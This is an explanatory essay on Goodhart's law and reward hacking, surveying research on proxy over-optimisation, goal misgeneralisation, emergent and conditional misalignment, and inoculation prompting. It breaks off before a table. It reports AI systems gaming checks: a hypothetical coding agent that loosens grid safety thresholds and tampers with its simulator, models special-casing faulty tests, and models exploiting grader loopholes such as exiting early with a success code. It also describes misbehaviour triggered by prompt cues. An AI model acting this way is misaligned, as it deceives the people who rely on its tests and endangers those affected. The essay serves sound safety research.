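The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) take the law to predict that optimising a proxy will at first improve performance on the true objective and then, beyond some point, reduce it.

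The effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on the proxy's errors. For example, suppose a model writes 1,000 answers. Each has a true value $V$ and an error $E$, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The evaluator sees only each answer's score, $S = V + E$, and picks the answer with the highest score.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is 3.24 on average. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score is about $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6$. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

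$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's expected value and expected error are therefore both about 2.3, although the average error over all 1,000 answers is zero. An evaluator who could see the true values would have picked an answer worth 3.24.

A less accurate proxy widens the gap. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the values, the highest-scoring answer scores about 10.2 and is worth about 1.0. With the original errors, the highest-scoring of a million answers scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. When the errors are independent and normal, more searching raises the score more than the value, but it still improves the chosen answer on average.

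### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values become rare only slowly. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve near the middle but produces a number above 100 about once in every 314 draws. A standard normal distribution practically never does.

If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution and the values are still normal, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers typically has a score of about 460, but its expected value is about 0.006. For a large score $s$, the expected value is now roughly $2/s$ instead of $s/2$, because a huge score almost always comes from a huge error and so provides almost no information about the value. The expected value is 0 for a single answer picked at random, about 0.06 for the highest-scoring of 100, and about 0.0006 for the highest-scoring of 10,000, so it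 rises with a little searching and then falls back towards zero.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, prevents this. Suppose a fraction $p(t)$ of the starting policy's outputs have errors above $t$. A new policy could choose from these outputs with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average score by at least $\epsilon t$, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

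$$\epsilon \log \frac{1}{p(t)}$$

If $p(t) = 1/t^2$, a policy with $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$ raises the average score by 1,000 at a divergence of under 0.03, which is too small for any practical penalty to prevent. The average value doesn't change, because value and error are independent. With normal errors, $\log(1/p(t))$ grows roughly as $t^2/2$, so the same policy would have a divergence of about 500 million.

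Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty can work if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, but that heavy-tailed errors allow a policy to earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but a designer can't easily rule out heavy tails from a sample, because a sample is least likely to contain the errors that matter.

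### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score, the "gold" reward, served as the true objective, so they could measure it as often as they liked.

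They expressed the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning respectively, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how soon the improvement reverses. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level at $d = 5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 200 billion. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary of the findings, the decline was smaller for larger reward models and for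 those trained on more data.

In the normal example, the best of 1,000 answers is worth 2.3 at $d = 2.4$, and the best of a million is worth 3.4 at $d = 3.6$. Value grows almost in proportion to $d$, as the formula predicts when $\beta$ is close to zero. A clearly positive $\beta$ is therefore evidence that reward models' errors are more harmful than independent normal errors, at least among the outputs that optimisation selects. However, the gold reward also came from a model, so these curves measure the gap between two reward models, not between a reward model and what people want.

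Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine simulated settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy and then collapsed. A later, partly flawed experiment by Wen and colleagues used people and known correct answers instead of a gold model. Approval rose while correctness barely changed.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

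Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), looked for proxies that carry no such risk. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

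A proxy reward $J_1$ and a true reward $J_2$ are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ increases $J_1$ but decreases $J_2$. The pair is unhackable if no such switch exists. An unhackable proxy may still give the same score to two policies that differ in true reward, but it never gives the worse policy a higher score.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth a certain amount to the owner and has a separate value under the proxy.

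| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The proxy never ranks fewer clean rooms above more |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than the third |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The kitchen alone is worth 3, but the proxy ranks it below the other two rooms, worth 2.5 |

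The table assumes that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random, the second proxy becomes hackable too. For example, the robot could clean only the attic, or it could take a gamble with a 40% chance of cleaning all three rooms and a 60% chance of cleaning none. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both reward functions. The gamble is worth $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ under the proxy but $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ to the owner, so the two reward functions rank the options in opposite orders.

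Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. A policy's expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. For any other pair of reward functions, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and some stochastic policy produces that change.

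The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. It no longer holds when the set of policies is finite. If at least two policies in such a set behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A pair counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves behaviour that training would never find. For instance, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but that reversal is not a practical concern. The definition also treats tiny and huge losses alike. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should ignore losses below some size and weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee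 of hacking", so although the theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, it does not imply that a failure will occur.

### A geometric account and a stopping rule

Karwowski and colleagues use the same weighted sums to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a region with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy's direction at first increases both rewards. Eventually the path reaches a face of the region and has to follow it, which may reduce the true reward.

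For example, an assistant might have 30 minutes to help customers. Solving a problem takes two minutes and sending a reassuring message takes one. The proxy gives a point for each, but the company cares only about solved problems. Starting from nothing, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to increase both equally, until the assistant solves 10 problems, sends 10 messages and runs out of time. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing problems with messages. Each problem it drops frees enough time for two messages, so it ends up sending 30 messages and solving no problems. The proxy has gone from 0 to 20 to 30, while the true reward, the number of solved problems, has gone from 0 to 10 and back to 0.

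The stopping rule uses how quickly the proxy improves. Let $\eta_i$ be the point for the policy at step $i$, $R_1$ the proxy's direction, and $\theta$ the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation should stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance. Once it falls below the threshold, further optimisation would do worse on at least one reward function within the angle $\theta$. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the length of $R_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops the assistant at 10 problems and 10 messages.

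This avoids the decline but doesn't find the best policy, which would solve 15 problems and send no messages. It can also stop too early. If the company had cared only about messages, the angle would again have been 45 degrees, and stopping would have left it with only 10 of the 30 messages it could have had.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the decline occurs by running simulations in small grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and environments with random transitions. They generated proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they chose the environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for language models. The stopping rule prevented the decline every time, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the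 environment.

The rule also needs a trustworthy value for the angle $\theta$. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, because developers can't characterise the gap between what they intend and what the trained system does. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expensive expert evaluations. That seems reasonable for properties experts can judge, but if the property is hidden from them too, their evaluations would give the angle between the proxy and their own opinion.

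### Treating means as ends

Rewarding progress towards a goal is a common source of error. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 reinforcement-learning experts to write a reward function for a simple grid world. The agent had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. 53% of the experts wrote reward functions whose best policy departed significantly from the task.

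Many of the experts had treated a reward as a rating of how good each step was, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time. If a reward function gives as much reward for quenching thirst as for eating, the agent can maximise it by standing at the water and drinking, even though the function may look like sensible encouragement.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how severe this can be when a system learns its reward from people's choices. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice fits both explanations equally well. An assistant that accepts the first explanation will cook more vegetables, while one that accepts the second will look for healthier ice cream.

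The example has three states. The agent begins in a common state with reward 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward $M$ and leads back to the common state. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average the agent can achieve.

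Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under this proxy, the full cycle earns 21 per 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in that state would have the same effect.

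Marklund and colleagues define the error precisely. Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the value of each state, meaning the future reward that an optimal agent can expect from it relative to the average. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

$$(1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

They prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

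They also show how ordinary training on comparisons could produce this error. The standard method assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour by the rewards within it. If people also consider where the clip leads, they will prefer a step into the intermediate state to a step that makes no progress. With unlimited comparisons between single steps, and enough overlap to connect all the states, the conflation is complete and the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant.

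A learned reward of this kind gives the bonus for progress again at every step, unlike the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, which cancel out over an episode.

An environment is vulnerable when the agent can't return often to the states with high reward but can remain in, or often revisit, states that are valuable only because of what they lead to. The video game Montezuma's Revenge fits this description, because a level ends once the player completes it but a ladder on the way there is always available. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game with a learned reward, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising easy exercises because a cured patient would stop coming. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation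 to be too restrictive for real systems. The result from the game shows that something similar can happen outside that example, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

### Conditions for a catastrophic outcome

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimising a flawed objective would lead to disaster, if the objective depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages occur because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which is a form of reward tampering. These changes could cause a far worse blackout.

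An incompetent agent would probably not cause this, because it would struggle to get any change accepted. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare two reference points. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best expected result from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An agent following such a policy is useless but mostly harmless. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best expected result from an agent that knows its environment perfectly and optimises a reward unrelated to those wishes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

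Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward $r^*$ that a proxy $\hat r$ must contain to keep performance above the threshold. It makes several strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.
- How good outcomes are is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.
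- Knowing how good one outcome is provides no information about any other.

Under these conditions, the information in bits is at least

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The KL term compares two coins whose chances of heads are the two numbers in brackets, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results that produce $\bar V$. The bound grows as $p_{\text{att}}$ shrinks because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Listing one good outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to rank enough good outcomes highly that the available outcome it ranks highest is likely to be good.

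For example, let $V^\dagger = 0.5$, let $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$, and let $p_{\text{att}}$ be one in a million. The KL term is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A single choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on comparisons would need at least 4 million of them, which is a lot of work but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Their conclusion that safe specification is impractical depends on these figures, which are illustrative and have not been measured.

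The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. Reward models are useful because a judgement about one answer helps to predict judgements about others. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much, because the outcomes in a group might be either all attainable or all unattainable. But a broad outcome such as "the lights stay on" is normally much easier to achieve than any particular set of logs in which they stay on. If the groups are this broad, $p_{\text{att}}$ rises and the bound shrinks.

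They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Consider an agent that maximises

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $P$ is its distribution over policies, $P_0$ is an uninformed starting distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of optimisation. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some value of $\lambda$ give a better result than $V_0$, as long as the best uninformed policies don't all perform equally well. This assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, so it doesn't conflict with the result of Kwa and colleagues, which relies on errors with no upper limit. The theorem establishes that a suitable strength exists, but it doesn't tell a designer how to find it.

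Current systems also don't fit the model exactly. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the trained system with fixed weights, so it isn't explicitly optimising the proxy once deployed. They leave open the question of when such a system would behave as if it were optimising the proxy.

### Hackable, harmful and catastrophic

A hackable proxy can still lead to a good result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that we can't infer from a pair of rewards being hackable whether the agent's policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. We can't infer this by comparing the policy with the best possible one either, because a policy can be much worse than the best and still be better than having no agent.

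They propose two other reference values. The baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and anything lower is harmful. The orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it follows the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. A performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

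$$V \leq \eta V^\perp + (1 - \eta) V^\emptyset$$

They illustrate this with a player who has spent a long time building a city in the building game Minecraft. The baseline is the city with the player still improving it. A very short program might fill the world with random blocks or only air, and either would destroy everything she had built. The worst possible result would be a city designed to horrify her, but probably only an agent trying to horrify her would build one. The orthogonal value therefore represents the loss of what people have achieved, without assuming malice.

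In a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieved 7.7 would be harmful, but like a robot that knocks over a vase, it would have lost only about 1% of the difference between these values. To be catastrophic to degree 0.9, it would have to achieve no more than 0.78.

Marklund and colleagues designed the orthogonal value partly to replace a definition they had used in an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. That definition was based on what a highly capable agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences. They now consider it problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about what such an agent is likely to do. The new definition avoids this problem, but their argument that the shortest programs describe worlds people would hate is informal and depends on using an ordinary programming language.

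The earlier examples look quite different from one another when compared with the baseline. The owner who wanted three clean rooms and rewarded only the attic has a hackable proxy, but she still gets a clean attic, which she wouldn't have without the robot. The company whose assistant sends 30 reassuring messages solves no more problems than it would without the assistant. The energy company could end up worse off than the baseline by losing a working grid.

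## What decides between properties that fit the signal equally well

A signal without errors gives an optimiser nothing to exploit, but several properties can still fit it equally well. Better records of training don't help tell them apart. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, describes a hypothetical monitor with access to every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient from training. If the checker is the only source of information about correctness, even this monitor can't determine which responses are correct.

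A trained network still behaves one way rather than another in a new situation, so something besides the training signal must influence its behavior. This could be the network's inductive bias, the order of its training stages, what it had learned beforehand, or the context in which it received the rewards.

### The first cases

Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained the CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin. It still ran, jumped and avoided enemies as well as before, which makes this a case of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an objective that matched the intended one only in training. Another of their agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, where it earned the same reward whether it pursued the colour or the shape. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it usually went to the gem.

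Shah and colleagues (2022) collected cases from other kinds of system. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and collected penalties. In another case, the prompt for the language model Gopher contained a few worked examples in which the model asked for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question.

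These cases established that goal misgeneralisation happens. They are less useful for predicting it, because the researchers in each case already suspected which rival goal to test for.

### Red things or crosses

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents are image-processing networks that move through small mazes towards an object such as a red cross. Reaching the object earns 1 point and ends the episode, and every other step subtracts 0.1. "Go to red things" and "go to crosses" therefore earn the same reward when the only object in the maze is a red cross.

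Brown and Young used 12 possible goal objects, in three colours and four shapes. They trained one agent on each, then retrained copies of these agents on a second goal, which gave them 108 agents. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first.

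Nothing in training required the agents to behave consistently in these tests, but they mostly did. For each agent, Brown and Young scored each object using the Elo system from chess, fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour or shape, probably because the maze walls were also black. In the yellow-gem experiment, however, colour had more influence than shape. Which property has more influence seems to depend on which features a particular network can easily pick out of particular images.

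Agents also kept a preference for features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and agents learned much less about the second goal's new features.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates training on those. Let $\phi$ list an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Let $w$ be the ten numbers, and let $S$ be a matrix that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The value of an object is then

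$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

When the maze contains only the goal, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry rule. For each stage of training, the method adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent on

$$J = \sigma(v) + \tau\, h(\sigma(v))$$

Here $h$ is the entropy, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and $\tau$ sets how much it counts. Without the entropy term, $v$ would keep growing for ever. With it, growth stops at $v = 1/\tau$. If the stage begins with the numbers $w_0$ and runs until growth stops, it ends with

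$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\; S^T\phi$$

The numerator is the value that the goal still lacks at the start of the stage. Training adds only this much, and most of it goes to the features that the network picks up easily. An agent that already values red highly therefore has little left to learn from a red cross.

Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value, 57 numbers in total, to the preferences of 298 agents, made up of the original 108 and another 190 trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. We can work out an example from their fitted matrix by assuming that all values start at zero, every stage runs until growth stops, and values are scaled so that the latest goal is worth 1.

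| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The first two agents finish training on the same red crosses with the same rewards, and both value a red cross at 1. But two thirds of that value comes from the shape in the first agent, while three quarters comes from the colour in the second. Given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, the first would favour the cross (0.63 to 0.25) and the second the ring (0.62 to 0.20). The last two rows show that a cross is worth more than twice as much if the agent met it first.

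These figures come from the model, but Brown and Young saw the same pattern in real agents. An agent trained on red crosses after learning to reach another red object had a far weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

They measured the method's errors by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, where lower is better:

| Method | Error on training histories held out of the fitting | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
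|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, with both stages treated as simultaneous | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, with the first stage ignored | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Even fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's observed behaviour leaves an error of 0.092, so the method achieves most of the improvement over guessing that such scores allow. The method predicted the more popular object in 87.71% of pairs, though this was on the data used to fit it. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

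The comparison also shows that the order of the stages accounts for only a small part of the variation in preferences. Ignoring the order barely affects the predictions, whereas ignoring the first stage entirely makes them much worse. Brown and Young found clear effects of order only when the two goals shared a feature.

These results come from one kind of network, one algorithm and one type of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. The matrix $S$ in effect describes these networks' visual perception, and there is no reason to expect it to carry over to a language model. The more general idea, that a new goal adds only what earlier training left out, might still apply to one.

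### Later training that leaves earlier training in place

Language models go through several stages of training too, and developers often hope that a later stage will correct an earlier one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice.

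Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 first on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

Mixing the good and bad examples into a single stage had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2% of the time if told to format answers as Python strings. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even at 90% insecure code.

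This is what one would expect if the models learned the rule that fitted all their data. The rule "behave well" fits the conversations but not the code, while "behave well, except in what looks like a coding exercise" fits both. The developer wanted the first rule and might reasonably have expected thousands of good examples to teach it.

### Perfect labels and suspicious reasoning

Training on a language model's output usually reinforces its written reasoning along with its answer, even when the label concerns only the answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found that the reinforced reasoning can matter more than the label.

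They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems along with some tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test. To pass them all, the program had to treat the faulty case as an exception, which counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

1. Generate solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones. It hacked 28% of the time.
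2. Throw away every hack. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, filtered them with another language model and checked the results by hand, which left 146 honest solutions.
3. Fine-tune the model on these solutions with the system prompt removed.

On new problems of exactly the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than before. Training it on honest solutions with the system prompt left in made it hack less. So training on honest answers could increase or reduce hacking, depending on the prompt that accompanied them.

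The most likely explanation is in the model's reasoning. Half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, 32% with a stated intention to pass them, and 20% with a note that a test was wrong. In one case, the reasoning noted that a test gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 and considered a workaround, but the final program was correct. Such reasoning is a natural response to the instructions in the original system prompt. When that prompt is removed, the training example teaches the model to reason this way without being asked, which may lead to a hack on another problem.

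When the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a great deal. If a model's reasoning already includes hacking, training on more such reasoning changes it little, but the model can still learn from the solutions' honest endings. In every model, though, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on hidden quirks that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own text.

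One objection from readers of the post was that the filter might have let some hacks through. Azarbal replied that she had searched the small dataset by hand and removed two or three hacks the filter had missed. She added that the effect first appeared in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge. The researchers hadn't tried training on the answers without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They doubt that this mechanism explains why frontier models hack today.

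Turner took the result as support for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. One commenter pointed out that this conflates two claims. Training on a piece of reasoning clearly makes the model more likely to write that reasoning again, and the experiment is good evidence for this. It is only indirect evidence that training strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text, because the gradient favours whatever change makes the text more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation.

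### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If removing an instruction to hack makes a model learn to hack, adding one might prevent it. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers change the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, train on the same responses as before, and then return to ordinary prompts.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in four settings. In one, they trained the base model Qwen 2 7B entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test, and added an instruction that the code should work for that test and fail on other inputs. They then measured how often the model's programs also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Instructions on unrelated subjects, such as avoiding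 the language C#, worked much less well.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had 2 or less. A model could fit these ratings fairly well by reading the review or by looking for the word "ambiance". The test data reversed the pattern. When the training prompt included an instruction to rate ambiance reviews higher, the model did much better on the reversed data, and the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

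In a separate paper with the same title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. They used the same answers in three runs and changed only the training prompt. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to other subjects. When the prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompt included an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

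Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish without the instruction and a 99% chance with it. Training on a Spanish answer raises the log-odds of Spanish in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability of answering in Spanish. The increase is therefore 99 times as large without the instruction as with it. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any less surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

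This would explain why prompts that strongly bring out a behaviour before training tend to prevent it best. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, the correlation between the two effects was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt brought out any hacking before training, probably because the base model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

Inoculation can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction work much less well. A developer probably couldn't have predicted this difference.

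More seriously, the unwanted behaviour may survive in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed standard tests but became misaligned again when given the inoculation prompt. Harmless prompts of a similar form and prompts with the opposite meaning could have the same effect. Training the models on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The models had apparently learned to misbehave when a prompt looked a certain way, a rule that fits the inoculated training data as well as "misbehave only on request".

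### A replication with open models

Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models that learned to reward hack in its production training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this would happen elsewhere, because Anthropic hasn't published its models' weights or the details of its training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and software.

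The experiments used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS, trained on difficult programming problems whose grader had three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by exiting early with a code that signals success. The models learned about the loopholes in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles and blog posts about the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention them. Because of a configuration mistake, some runs combined the documents with the prompt describing the loopholes.

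In most runs, the model learned to hack. In the prompted setting, all four models learned to hack under most strengths of the KL penalty, despite the instruction. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned to hack with both random seeds, while neither GPT-OSS model did. When the documents and prompt were combined, all four models learned to hack.

Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table gives the average misalignment rate across the tests and the rate on the Frame Colleague test, which accounted for most of the increase in the document setting. The rows for the prompted setting come from runs that Golechha and colleagues selected as their most misaligned.

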